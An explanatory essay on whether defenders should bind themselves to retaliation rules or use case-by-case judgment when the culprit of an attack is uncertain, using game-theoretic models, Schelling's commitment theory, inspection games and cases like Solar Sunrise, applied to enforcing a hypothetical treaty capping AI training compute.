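# Binding Retaliation Rules or Case-by-Case Judgment When the Culprit Is Uncertain

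## The choice between a binding rule and case-by-case judgment

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening to make the attacker suffer. In the classic cases, everyone can identify the attacker, as when an army crosses a border. Deterrence is harder when a state cannot tell who attacked it, or whether anyone did. This is common with hacking and sabotage, and probably with cheating on arms treaties. Such a state can bind itself in advance to punish whenever certain evidence appears, or it can wait for the evidence and then decide. A binding rule makes the threat easier to believe than case-by-case judgment does, but it also means that more innocent parties will suffer.

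Suppose a group of states has agreed that nobody will train an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. (Training is the computation that produces a model, and the largest runs keep thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks.) The group's monitors notice a data centre that has drawn full power for six weeks and a shipment of chips that no declared project accounts for. The host government could be responsible, or a company renting space in the building, or a second government using that company as a front. The activity could also be a legal weather simulation. The group has threatened to stop chip sales to any violator. If it adopted a rule two years ago that this pattern of evidence ends the host country's chip imports within thirty days, the imports stop unless somebody breaks the rule. If it has no such rule, ministers meet this week to argue about how to respond.

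The defender is the group that threatens to punish, and the suspects are the three parties. The signal is everything the monitors observe, taken as one piece of evidence. A binding rule is a response that the defender fixed beforehand and cannot easily abandon, and the trigger is the evidence that sets it off. Discretion means deciding how to respond after seeing the evidence.

### What makes a threat deter

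An attacker who thinks ahead compares what it expects to gain with the punishment it expects to suffer. Attribution means establishing whether an attack happened and who was responsible. When attribution is uncertain, the expected punishment shrinks, so a penalty that lands only 40% of the time counts for about 40% of its size. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) refine this calculation in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. In their mathematical model, which they built with cyberwarfare in mind, a suspect considers how much an attack *raises* its chance of punishment. If attacking brings punishment 60% of the time and doing nothing brings it 20% of the time, only the 40-point difference deters. Punishing the innocent is therefore unfair and also leaves every suspect with less to lose by attacking.

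All of this assumes that the suspect believes the threat. Some threats are credible without any effort. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard French people doubt that those troops would defend France. A defender has to work to make a threat credible when carrying it out would hurt the defender, as cutting off a large customer for chips plausibly would.

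### Three errors of attribution

Baliga and colleagues sort the mistakes a defender can make into three types, each of which has happened.

A detection failure occurs when the victim of an attack sees no sign of one. Stuxnet, a computer worm, made centrifuges at Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz malfunction for more than a year. The Iranians blamed bad parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people, until security researchers in Europe found the worm on computers around the world. Because the Iranians suspected their own people, the case is also partly a wrong-culprit error. Even a strict retaliation rule helps little when an attack looks like a maintenance problem.

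In a misidentification, the signal points to the wrong suspect. In February 1998 someone broke into at least eleven US Defense Department systems while the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq. Investigators traced the intrusions, codenamed Solar Sunrise, through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the only gateways into Iraq, according to the National Security Archive (2023). The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reports that the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps by Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. After three weeks investigators found that the hackers were two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, guided by an older teenager in Israel.

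It is less clear how firmly officials blamed Iraq. Baliga and colleagues write that the investigation at first attributed the attacks to Baghdad. Kozaryn (1998) described it as an open question whether ordinary hackers or Iraq was responsible in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, a Defense Department story from that March. It may be fairer to call Solar Sunrise a misidentification that officials came close to acting on.

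A false alarm signals an attack when none took place. In August 2018 the security firm Lookout found a fake login page for VoteBuilder, the voter database service of the US Democratic National Committee. The page came down within hours, SecurityWeek reported, and the FBI opened an investigation. Barrow (2018) reported in *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* that a technology company hired by Michigan Democrats to test the party's security was responsible for the page. The national committee had not authorised the test, which looked like an attack because it imitated real attacks on the voter file.

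Solar Sunrise also shows that the signal is only part of what makes a suspect look guilty. Routing an attack through the Emirates would have meant little in a quiet month, but with war looming it suggested Iraq. A defender combines the signal with its prior beliefs to reach a posterior probability of guilt, so two defenders with the same logs but different prior beliefs can reasonably suspect different culprits. Attackers also know that prior beliefs affect attribution. When Russian security agencies broke into the Democratic National Committee's servers in 2016, they posed as a lone Romanian hacker, and the breach was first attributed to him.

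### Why a willing punisher hesitates afterwards

A defender may sincerely intend to punish and still prefer not to when the time comes, even when it has no doubt about the culprit. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considered threats of mutual harm, such as a costly strike over a few cents of pay, and pointed out that the party making such a threat has no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after. Once the event the threat was meant to prevent has happened, carrying out the threat only adds a second loss, and both sides would like to find a way out. In the chip case, the forbidden model already exists by the time the ministers meet, so a sales ban would lose the group's own chipmakers a customer without deleting the model.

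The other reason is the risk of punishing the wrong party. Baliga and colleagues isolate this risk by assuming away the first problem. In their model, the defender always gains something from punishing a culprit it is sure of, whether by disrupting an attack still under way, building a reputation or satisfying a desire for revenge. It also suffers a loss, set at 1, if the party it punishes is innocent. The defender therefore punishes a suspect only if the gain from punishing exceeds the probability that the suspect is innocent.

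In an invented example, the gain is 0.3, so the group must be at least 70% sure of a suspect's guilt before punishing it. The group's analysts put the host government at 45%, the company at 25%, the second government at 15%, and the weather simulation at 15%. Although there is an 85% chance that somebody broke the agreement, the group punishes nobody because no single suspect reaches 70%, and each suspect could have worked this out before starting.

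These two reasons have different implications for policy. A rule that binds the defender to retaliate looks like a clear improvement if the defender holds back only because punishment has become pointless. But if it holds back because it might hurt an innocent party, the rule overrides a well-founded concern. In practice the two reasons will usually be mixed, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which one is at work.

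### Schelling's account of commitment

Schelling's answer to the first problem was that a party can gain by giving up some of its own choices. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In his example, a man wants to buy a house for $16,000, but the seller knows it is worth $20,000 to him. Saying "I won't go above sixteen" achieves nothing. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He will not pay it, and he only has to show the seller the contract to prove it.

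The bet works only if the seller can see it and the buyer can't escape it. Schelling noted that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the easier a commitment is to renegotiate, the weaker it is.

He applied the same reasoning to threats and recommended leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion." If the limits are vague, the threatened party can foresee that both sides will want to interpret them leniently when the time comes. His example was the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe. In 1950 its administrators announced that they would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But they had not settled the baseline amounts, and settling them would take judgment, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had lost anything. As a result, the plan to vary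 allotments was not very believable.

A precise threat may also have to target something visible other than the real offence. Schelling suggested penalties for carrying weapons rather than using them, and for suspicious behaviour rather than observed misdeeds. This part of his account bears most directly on uncertain evidence. A rule against unexplained chip shipments is far easier to apply than a rule against forbidden training, and it leaves much less room to dispute whether the trigger has occurred. But because some unexplained shipments are innocent, it also guarantees some wrongful retaliation, meaning punishment of a suspect who did not commit the real offence.

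When Schelling wrote, doubt about who had attacked seemed a minor concern. The policy question of the mid-1950s, according to the historian Fontaine, was how the United States could demonstrate its commitment to the "free world", and nobody expected to be unsure who had invaded West Germany. Schelling could therefore remark that a deterrent threat cannot be too large as long as people believe it, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. This holds only if real attacks alone trigger retaliation. If false alarms can also trigger it, the defender will sometimes have to carry out a threat that everyone obeyed, and then the threat's size matters a great deal.

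### How states bind themselves

Law is one way for a government to bind itself. If the legislature has fixed the government's position and will not meet again in time to change it, the government can truthfully tell others that it cannot change course. Some laws are also written to guard against the government changing its mind. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false.

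Treaties and public pledges leave the choice open but make it more damaging to back down. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa, now Taiwan, alongside an agreement with its government. Schelling interpreted the two as a public ceremony, staged for China and the Soviet Union, which ensured that backing down would do intolerable damage to American prestige. President Kennedy's pledge during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also settled in advance who would be held responsible. He announced that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as an attack by the Soviet Union, so it would not matter who in Cuba had fired it. A rule that holds the host country responsible for whatever happens in its data centres settles attribution in the same way.

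A defender can also delegate the decision to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who suffers none of the further consequences. During the 1964 presidential campaign, some people proposed giving military commanders in the field advance authority to use nuclear weapons, partly so that military boldness would replace civilian hesitation, or at least appear to. Or the defender can leave almost no decision to make. The garrison in West Berlin, with about 7,000 American troops, could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its destruction would have made American involvement close to unavoidable. Machines do this most completely. The time lock on a bank vault protects the manager from robbers because the manager cannot open it, and Khrushchev claimed something similar for Soviet rockets in 1959.

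### The range between rule and discretion

None of these devices binds completely, because legislatures can repeal laws and governments can reinterpret treaties. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the Western powers had a firm commitment to their own sectors and a vague one to the city as a whole, and they interpreted the vague one as not requiring force. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably predicted that interpretation. Even the firm commitment was open-ended, since everyone expected some response to an assault on West Berlin but no one could have said what it would be.

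How much a defender would lose by departing from its rule therefore matters more than whether it has one. The house buyer makes a commitment whether his forfeit is large or small. Any forfeit above $4,000 holds him at $16,000, but a forfeit of $500 gives him little, because the seller could still push him to nearly $19,500.

Defenders can also commit to a chance of punishment instead of certain punishment. *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes (Slantchev, 2014), lists manipulating risk as a way to make threats credible, along with reducing one's freedom of action and changing one's future payoffs. Schelling (1960) worked out a simple case in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Suppose the other side gains 1 if it disobeys and escapes punishment, and loses X if it disobeys and is punished. The threat works if the chance of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X), so when X is 4, any chance above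 20% is enough. If the threat fails, the expected damage is lower because the defender punishes only some of the time. Schelling had in mind failures such as misjudging what the other side wants or not getting the message across, but the same reasoning plausibly extends to false alarms. He also proposed breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the defender can show early on that it will carry them out.

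Other designs keep the full penalty but change who can stop it. A rule may include an override, which lets someone halt or change the required response. Under a snapback procedure, suspended sanctions return unless someone acts to prevent it. A defender with complete discretion may still be fairly predictable if it has a reputation for toughness.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models can show what follows from stated assumptions. Baliga and colleagues prove that a defender deters better if it can commit in advance, though not by punishing harder after every signal. Governments may not calculate that way, and Schelling warned that a theory of rational conflict might be either a good approximation or a caricature. Experiments can vary one thing at a time, such as whether a threat is automatic, which gives better evidence of cause and effect, but the stakes are usually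 small and the players are not running a state. Laws that require punishment provide many cases with real stakes, but other things tend to change at the same time as the law, and courts and police are not in the same position as rival governments. Historical episodes in which governments kept the decision open most closely resemble the AI case, but they are probably the hardest to learn from, since there are few of them and an attack that never happened leaves little trace. The texts of proposed AI agreements show what their drafters want states to do, which may not be what states would do. A worked numerical example can show which assumptions most affect the answer, but not what the true values are.

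## What a binding rule gains against a single suspect

With only one suspect, misidentification is impossible, but detection failures and false alarms remain. Those two errors are enough to make a binding rule conflict with case-by-case judgment. Baliga and colleagues' model allows any number of suspects, but the one-suspect version can be solved by hand.

### The model with one suspect

In each period the suspect may get an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then observes a signal and decides whether to punish. In the simplest version, the signal either indicates an attack or indicates no attack. It indicates an attack more often after a real one, but sometimes does so when there was none.

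The suspect gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if punished, whether or not it is guilty. If *x* is 1/3, the gain from attacking is a third of the loss from punishment. The defender loses *K* if attacked. It gains *y* from punishing a guilty suspect and loses 1 − *y* from punishing an innocent one.

The suspect attacks if *x* is larger than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of punishment. If the defender punishes the suspect after a share *r* of the signals that point to an attack, that amount is *r* multiplied by the difference between how often such signals appear after an attack and how often they appear without one. Deterrence therefore needs a signal that is more likely after an attack than without one, and a defender that acts on it.

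A defender with discretion gets an average payoff of *y* − (1 − *β*) from punishing, where *β* is the posterior probability that the suspect is guilty. As in the earlier chip example, the defender should therefore punish when *y* exceeds the probability of innocence. But *β* depends on how often the suspect attacks, and the suspect chooses that based on how often it expects the defender to punish.

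### Discretion in a worked example

One example in the paper concerns attacks on the United States that appear to come from North Korean servers. The suspect can attack in every period and gains 1/3 from an attack. The defender gains 1/2 from punishing a guilty suspect and loses 1/2 from punishing an innocent one. A signal of attack appears with probability 3/4 after an attack and 1/4 otherwise.

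Neither side can settle on a predictable course here. If the suspect never attacked, every signal would be a false alarm and the defender would ignore them all, so the suspect could attack without being punished. If the suspect always attacked, the defender would punish every signal. Attacking would then raise the chance of punishment by 50 percentage points, too much for a gain of 1/3, and the suspect would stop.

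In the only stable outcome, each side acts unpredictably and leaves the other indifferent between its options. The defender is indifferent when a signal means a 50% chance of guilt. If the suspect attacks with probability *p*, the chance that it is guilty after a signal is 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*), which equals 1/2 when *p* is 1/4. The suspect is indifferent when attacking adds 1/3 to its chance of being punished. Since a signal is 50 percentage points more likely after an attack, the defender has to punish the suspect after 2/3 of signals.

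The retaliation probabilities in the model don't require governments to choose at random, which they presumably don't do. In the full model, only the defender knows how much it benefits from punishing, so its choices can look random to a suspect. Baliga and colleagues also note that the probability of punishment can represent the intensity of the response.

Over 48 periods, on average, the suspect attacks 12 times, and the defender sees a signal for nine attacks and misses three. The 36 quiet periods produce another nine signals, all false alarms. The defender punishes after 12 of the 18 signals, so it punishes a guilty suspect six times and an innocent one six times. The gains and losses from punishing cancel out, leaving the defender with the damage from the 12 attacks, an average of *K*/4 per period.

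Under discretion, the suspect's gain does not affect how often it attacks. If the gain rose from 1/3 to 0.4, the defender would punish 80% of signals instead of 67%, and the suspect would still attack a quarter of the time. Attacks have to be common enough for the defender to believe a signal and punish. If they became rarer, the defender would stop punishing, and the suspect would attack more often again.

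### The same example under a rule

Baliga and colleagues do not work out a binding rule for these numbers, but their cutoffs are enough to derive one. Suppose the defender commits in advance to punish 2/3 of signals, the same rate as before, whatever it believes when a signal arrives. An attack still raises the chance of punishment by 1/3, so the suspect gains nothing by attacking. If the defender commits to 68% instead, the suspect strictly loses by attacking, so the attacks stop.

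The defender still gets 12 false alarms over 48 quiet periods and responds to eight of them by punishing an innocent party. Each punishment lowers the defender's payoff by 1/2, an average loss of 1/12 per quiet period. The table also includes a stricter rule that punishes every signal.

| Over 48 periods | Discretion | Rule: punish 2/3 of signals | Rule: punish every signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 12 | 0 | 0 |
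| Signals of attack | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Punishments of a guilty suspect | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Punishments of an innocent suspect | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Defender's total payoff | −12*K* | −4 | −6 |

The two-thirds rule beats discretion if *K*, the harm an attack does to the defender, is more than 1/3. Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender would always rather avoid an attack than suffer one and punish it correctly. In this example, that makes *K* at least 1/2, so the rule is always better under their assumptions. Without them, the rule can be worse. If the attack is a nuisance intrusion with a *K* of 0.2, the defender loses an average of 0.05 per period under discretion and about 0.083 under the rule.

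Under the rule, wrongful retaliation rises from 1/8 of periods to 1/6, even though the total number of punishments falls from 12 to 8. It rises because there are more quiet periods. In each quiet period, the suspect's risk of wrongful punishment is 1/6 under either policy, since there is a 1/4 chance of a false alarm and a 2/3 chance that the defender acts on it. The suspect's average payoff is −1/6 under both policies, so the rule does not make it worse off.

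In this example, the rule works because a defender who sets it in advance can also count the attacks it will prevent, not because it is harsher. Under discretion, the defender decides after the attack has or has not happened, so it weighs only the costs and benefits of that one punishment. The benefit of preventing attacks is a separate term in the paper's general formula for the best rule. This term grows with the cost of an attack, with how much an attack raises the chance of the signal, and with the likelihood that the suspect's gain from attacking is close to the minimum that would make it willing to attack.

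### How much depends on the numbers

The two-thirds rule leaves no margin for error about the suspect's gain from attacking. If that gain is really 0.4, a rise of 1/3 in the chance of punishment doesn't deter the suspect, who attacks in every period. With *K* at 1, the defender's average payoff is then −0.75, compared with −0.25 under discretion. A defender with discretion would presumably notice the attacks and start punishing more, but a defender bound to the two-thirds rate could not. Punishing every signal deters any suspect whose gain is below 1/2, but it leads to four more wrongful punishments over 48 periods and beats discretion only if *K* is above 1/2.

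Some signals are too weak for any rule to deter an attack. If false alarms appeared in 45% of quiet periods instead of 25%, an attack would raise the chance of a signal by only 30 points. Even certain punishment after every signal would then fail to deter a suspect who gains 1/3 from attacking, and the rule would add wrongful retaliation without preventing attacks.

The example also gives the suspect an opportunity in every period, which favours the rule. Suppose an opportunity comes in only one period out of ten. Even a suspect who takes every opportunity is then only 25% likely to be guilty after a signal. That is below the 50% the defender needs, so a defender with discretion never punishes, the suspect attacks whenever it can, and the average damage is *K*/10. The two-thirds rule would stop these attacks, but false alarms can still occur in every period, so the rule still causes an average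 loss of 1/12. It is now better than discretion only if *K* is above 5/6, even though discretion deters no attacks.

### Why the defender wants to abandon the rule

A defender has less reason to carry out a binding rule on any given occasion when the rule deters well. If a signal arrives after the rule has worked for years, there is almost no chance that the suspect is guilty, because the suspect has no reason to attack and everyone knows it. Under discretion, the same signal meant a 50% chance of guilt. Punishing the suspect would lower the defender's payoff by 1/2, and letting the suspect off would not lower it at all that day.

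The defender has good reason to be reluctant to retaliate, since the suspect is innocent every time, but acting on that reluctance is bad policy. If the suspect expects to be let off, it can gain 1/3 by attacking without being punished, and the two sides return to the outcome under discretion, with an attack every fourth period.

A commitment must therefore make the defender lose more than 1/2 each time it skips a punishment. Baliga and colleagues suggest that a branch of the military could announce a doctrine and penalise commanders who depart from it. They also point to delegation, and report that by 2018 the United States had handed many decisions on cyber retaliation to the commander of US Cyber Command, with minimal consultation of other agencies. Such delegation probably does not amount to a binding rule, because a commander with authority to retaliate can also decline to.

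A rule that punishes only some signals is also hard to check. If the defender lets a signal pass, an observer cannot tell whether the rule allowed this or the defender backed down. The defender could solve this by using a public lottery or by responding to every signal at two-thirds of full severity. The second option deters equally well if the harm to the suspect is proportional to severity, and anyone can see whether the defender has complied.

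Partial commitment may bring its own problems. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) study a defender who knows exactly who is challenging it, while the challenger is unsure whether the defender is willing to fight. The defender can make backing down more damaging to itself, for example by staking its reputation on a threat. If it can make backing down damaging enough, this is its best approach. If it cannot, weak defenders bluff, challengers sometimes test the threat, and some of them meet a defender who fights. The defender then does better to stay free to fight or back down and to commit only to how it will reveal its resolve, through a law or an automated system that ties visible, costly steps to its level of resolve. The model contains no false alarms, so it bears only indirectly on uncertain evidence, but it suggests that a partly binding threat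 can be worse than a commitment to how resolve will be revealed.

### Inspectors who announce their plans

The result in the worked example has a precedent in the theory of inspection games, which mathematicians developed partly for arms control. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is keeping a promise. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, assumed that the inspector could announce the probabilities of inspection in advance. The other party could not make a similar announcement, because it had promised to comply and could not openly threaten to break its word. Members of an AI agreement would be in the same position, though a state that never signed one would not be.

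Later work calls this arrangement inspector leadership, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe it as a natural fit for such problems. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general proof for games in which each side has two options. Both sides randomise unless the inspector can commit. An inspector that commits announces the same probability it would have used anyway, the other party complies, and the inspector is better off while the other party's payoff is unchanged. In the North Korean example, likewise, the punishment rate stayed at 2/3 and the suspect's payoff at −1/6.

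In his proof, von Stengel has to explain why a party that is indifferent between complying and cheating would comply. His answer is that the inspector could always announce a slightly higher probability, which would make compliance strictly better for that party and leave the inspector almost as well off. The same step took the defender's rule from two-thirds to 68%. He also imagines the inspector using a "roulette wheel" so that others can verify the announced probability. In his game the inspector has a fixed number of inspections, and the other party complies only while some remain, because cheating is safe once they are used up.

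These inspectors never accuse an innocent party, because an inspection always reveals the truth. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, drop that assumption. Their inspector works from noisy measurements, such as records of nuclear material, and announces beforehand which readings will raise an alarm. A stricter test catches more violations but also produces more false alarms. In the simplest version of their model, the best test makes the other party expect to lose as much from cheating as it would lose to false alarms while complying. The other party then complies, so every alarm is false.

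Putting the worked example's numbers into Avenhaus and Okada's condition gives a false-alarm probability of 1/6, the same rate of wrongful retaliation as before. The example does not fit their model exactly, because they assume that a false alarm hurts an innocent party less than detection hurts a guilty one. In the example, the guilty suspect loses less than the innocent one because it keeps its gain from the attack. They also find that if early detection has no special value, the inspector can wait for all the measurements before deciding, since waiting only adds information. They report that various international safeguards systems announce their inspection procedures in this way.

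### Whether the suspect can see the rule

So far we have assumed that the suspect sees the defender's rule perfectly, even though the defender sees the suspect's behaviour imperfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) dropped the assumption that the first move is perfectly observed, and found that the advantage of moving first disappears with even slight noise in what the other side sees.

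A game in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), adapted from Bagwell's, shows how this happens. A leader chooses first, and a follower responds. We can call the leader's options firm and soft, and the follower's yield and resist. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is firm | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
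| Leader is soft | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, it yields to a firm leader and resists a soft one, so the leader chooses firm and earns 4.80. Suppose instead that the follower receives a report of the choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader chose firm, it will treat any report of "soft" as a mistake and yield anyway. But then the leader would do better to choose soft and earn 6.40, so the follower cannot be certain that the leader chose firm. The only stable outcome without randomising is that the leader chooses soft and the follower resists, which gives the leader 3.20 and no advantage from moving first.

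The same argument applies to a deterrent rule. If the suspect were certain that the defender had bound itself, it would dismiss a leaked memo saying otherwise. The defender could then skip the commitment, avoid all the wrongful punishments and still deter the suspect. A suspect that understands this has reason to doubt the rule.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If both sides can randomise, the game also has an equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the example with 1% errors, the leader chooses firm 99% of the time. A report of "soft" is then equally likely to be true or mistaken, and the follower yields to it about half the time. The leader earns about 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. The follower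 has a reason to pay attention to the reports because the leader occasionally chooses soft. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended this kind of result to games with more players, showing that small noise leaves at least one of the original outcomes approximately intact, except in games with special payoffs.

Both equilibria exist in theory, so it matters which one people reach in practice. Huck and Müller had 120 students play the game for money over five rounds, with a new partner each time. With 1% errors, 19 of the 20 leaders chose firm in the last round. With 10% errors, only 7 of 20 did so in the first round, but 14 did by the fifth. In a separate ten-round session with 10% errors, the number rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Followers mostly trusted the report, resisting after only 16 of the 212 "firm" reports, and the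 leaders learned to rely on this. The stakes were small, and the students knew the exact error rate, which a foreign government trying to interpret a military doctrine would not. Still, the results count against the idea that a little noise destroys commitment in practice.

A related problem arises when observing the rule takes effort. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a little effort required to observe the leader's move can leave both sides with the payoffs they would have had if the move were invisible, presumably because a follower who feels sure of the move won't bother to check it, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to stay firm. The same paper finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, shows that commitment can also keep its value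 among rational players when the follower can choose how precisely to observe.

A defender should probably make the rule public and easy to verify. A published statute with a stated trigger leaves a suspect little to misread and takes almost no effort to check. With a classified doctrine, the suspect has to rely on leaks and guesswork, and the defender may suffer the consequences of wrongful retaliation without gaining much deterrence.

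## Which evidence a rule should punish when there are several suspects

The monitors in the chip example suspected a host government, a company and a second government. With several suspects, the defender can again blame the wrong one. Evidence that makes one suspect look guiltier also makes the others look more innocent. A defender writing a rule therefore has to decide which evidence should trigger punishment, and whom to punish for it.

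### How suspects hide behind each other

In Baliga and colleagues' full model, at most one suspect has a chance to attack in each period, and the defender doesn't know which. When a signal arrives, the defender divides its suspicion among the suspects according to how often each one attacks and how often that suspect's attacks produce that signal.

In one of their examples, which uses invented numbers, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the suspects. In each period, it is equally likely that Israel, Saudi Arabia or nobody has an opportunity to attack. Iran must be 75% sure who attacked before it punishes anyone. Two-thirds of Israeli attacks produce a signal that looks Israeli, and Iran misses the rest. Saudi attacks are equally likely to look Israeli, to look unmistakably Saudi, or to go unnoticed. There are no false alarms.

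Israel gains 1 from an attack at 80% of its opportunities and 1/2 at the others. Saudi Arabia gains 1 at 50% of its opportunities and 1/4 at the others. In equilibrium, each attacks only when it would gain 1. A signal that points to Israel then comes from Israel 76% of the time, which is just enough for Iran to punish. The threat of punishment prevents the less valuable attacks.

If Saudi Arabia's smaller gain is 1/2 instead of 1/4, punishment no longer deters it, and it attacks at every opportunity. Nothing about Israel has changed, but only 62% of the signals that point to Israel now come from Israel, so Iran stops punishing Israel. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity. Baliga and colleagues prove more generally that if one suspect becomes more aggressive, every suspect attacks at least as often as before.

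Better detection can start the same process. In the paper's version, Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but the signals point to Saudi Arabia. Signals pointing to Saudi Arabia become too unreliable to act on, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes signals pointing to Israel unreliable too, and Iran punishes nobody. Attacks rise from 39 to 60 in every 90 periods, even though Iran now misses fewer of them.

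The model has only one equilibrium, whereas models of crime waves often have several, with different levels of crime. In those models, each extra crime uses up police time. Here, suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the others, so if all suspects attacked twice as often, each would look at least as guilty as before.

Attackers do try to hide behind more obvious suspects. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. North Korea was already a natural suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures. Baliga and colleagues think that such cover helped make Russia more aggressive. That is plausible, but the incident doesn't prove it, since Russia might have attacked without the cover.

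### What a rule changes

A binding rule could prevent the collapse in the Iranian example. If Iran, with its improved detection, commits to punishing Israel after every Israeli-looking signal and Saudi Arabia after every Saudi-looking one, both suspects again attack only when they would gain 1. The number of attacks in 90 periods falls from 60 to 39. Iran punishes the right suspect 21 times and the wrong one 13 times. It is better off than with 60 unpunished attacks if each attack lowers its payoff by more than about 0.21, which the model's assumptions guarantee.

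This may not be Iran's best rule, but the paper's Theorem 4 shows that, in general, no suspect attacks more often under the best rule than under discretion. For each suspect, there is also at least one signal after which the defender punishes that suspect at least as often as under discretion.

The theorem follows from a change in the defender's cutoff. With discretion, the defender punishes when its gain from punishing, *y*, exceeds the probability that the suspect is innocent, 1 − *β*. Under the best rule, after some rearranging, it punishes when

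*y* > (1 − *β*) − *q* × *f* × *d* × *L* / *P*

The subtracted term is the value of deterring future attacks. It contains five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the suspect gets an opportunity to attack.
- *f* measures how likely the suspect's gain is to lie close to the point where it would be indifferent between attacking and not.
- *d* is how much more likely the signal is after an attack by this suspect than when nobody attacks.
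- *L* is what one more attack by this suspect would cost the defender, including the right and wrong punishments that would follow.
- *P* is the overall probability of the signal.

At any given attack rates, the extra term makes the defender harsher than under discretion. Suspects respond by attacking less, so an attack by any one of them is less likely to be blamed on the others.

A rule also weakens the link between suspects. When the defender uses discretion, a more aggressive suspect makes all the others more aggressive. A defender bound by a rule has a reason to resist this effect, because if it punishes the aggressive suspect more readily, an attack by anyone else is more likely to lead it to punish the wrong party. This raises *L* for the other suspects and makes deterring them more valuable.

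### Targeting suspects who can be deterred

The formula also shows where extra punishment helps most. Suppose one government gains 0.9 from each attack and another gains 0.3, and the best available evidence is 50 percentage points more likely after an attack by the government it points to than otherwise. Punishing the first government every time this evidence points to it would not deter it, but punishing the second a little over 60% of the time would. Once the second stops attacking, ambiguous evidence points more clearly to the first.

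The defender would still punish the first government often, because that government is probably guilty, but the defender would do so even without a rule. The extra severity that a rule makes possible should go to suspects whose decisions it can change.

Baliga and colleagues use this to criticise the US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy, which focused on Russia and China. In a policy essay, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, they recommend focusing instead on the most "deterrable" adversaries. These are states whose attacks are easy to attribute and that respond strongly to punishment, perhaps because their own networks are vulnerable.

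This advice is hard to apply because a state that is almost deterred may look just like one that never wanted to attack, whereas a very aggressive state reveals itself by attacking. Another result in the paper is that a suspect that can imitate others prefers to imitate those that are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. A rule that reliably punishes one state's distinctive methods could therefore make those methods more attractive to copy, especially for someone who wants that state punished. Baliga raised this possibility in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), noting that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to fake a Chinese hack.

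### Evidence that deters nothing

Even a defender who wants to be tough should ignore some signals. Baliga and colleagues show this in an example with one suspect and three possible signals. The suspect has an opportunity to attack in half of all periods.

| Signal | Probability after an attack | Probability without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of attack | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Middle signal | 1/3 | 1/3 |
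| Strong signal | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The suspect gains either 1/4 or 1 from an attack, with equal probability. The defender gains either 1/5 or 3/5 from punishing a guilty suspect, also with equal probability, and loses 1 from being attacked.

Under discretion, the suspect attacks at every opportunity, so it is guilty in half of all periods. A middle signal leaves the probability of guilt at 50%, and a strong signal raises it to 75%. When the defender's gain is 3/5, it needs to be only 40% sure of guilt, so it punishes after either signal. When its gain is 1/5, it needs to be 80% sure, so it never punishes. Each signal therefore leads to punishment half the time.

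Punishing a suspect after a middle signal has no deterrent effect, because attacking does not make that signal more likely. The defender is punishing the suspect for its reputation. Only punishment after a strong signal deters, since an attack makes that signal 33 percentage points more likely. The defender punishes after half of strong signals, so an attack raises the chance of punishment by about 17 percentage points, which is too little to deter a suspect who gains 1/4 from attacking.

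The best rule never punishes after a middle signal and punishes three-quarters of the time after a strong one. After a strong signal, the defender always punishes when its own gain is 3/5 and punishes half the time when its gain is 1/5. Under this rule, an attack raises the chance of punishment by 25 percentage points, just enough to deter the suspect when it would gain 1/4 from attacking. No rule can deter a suspect that would gain 1.

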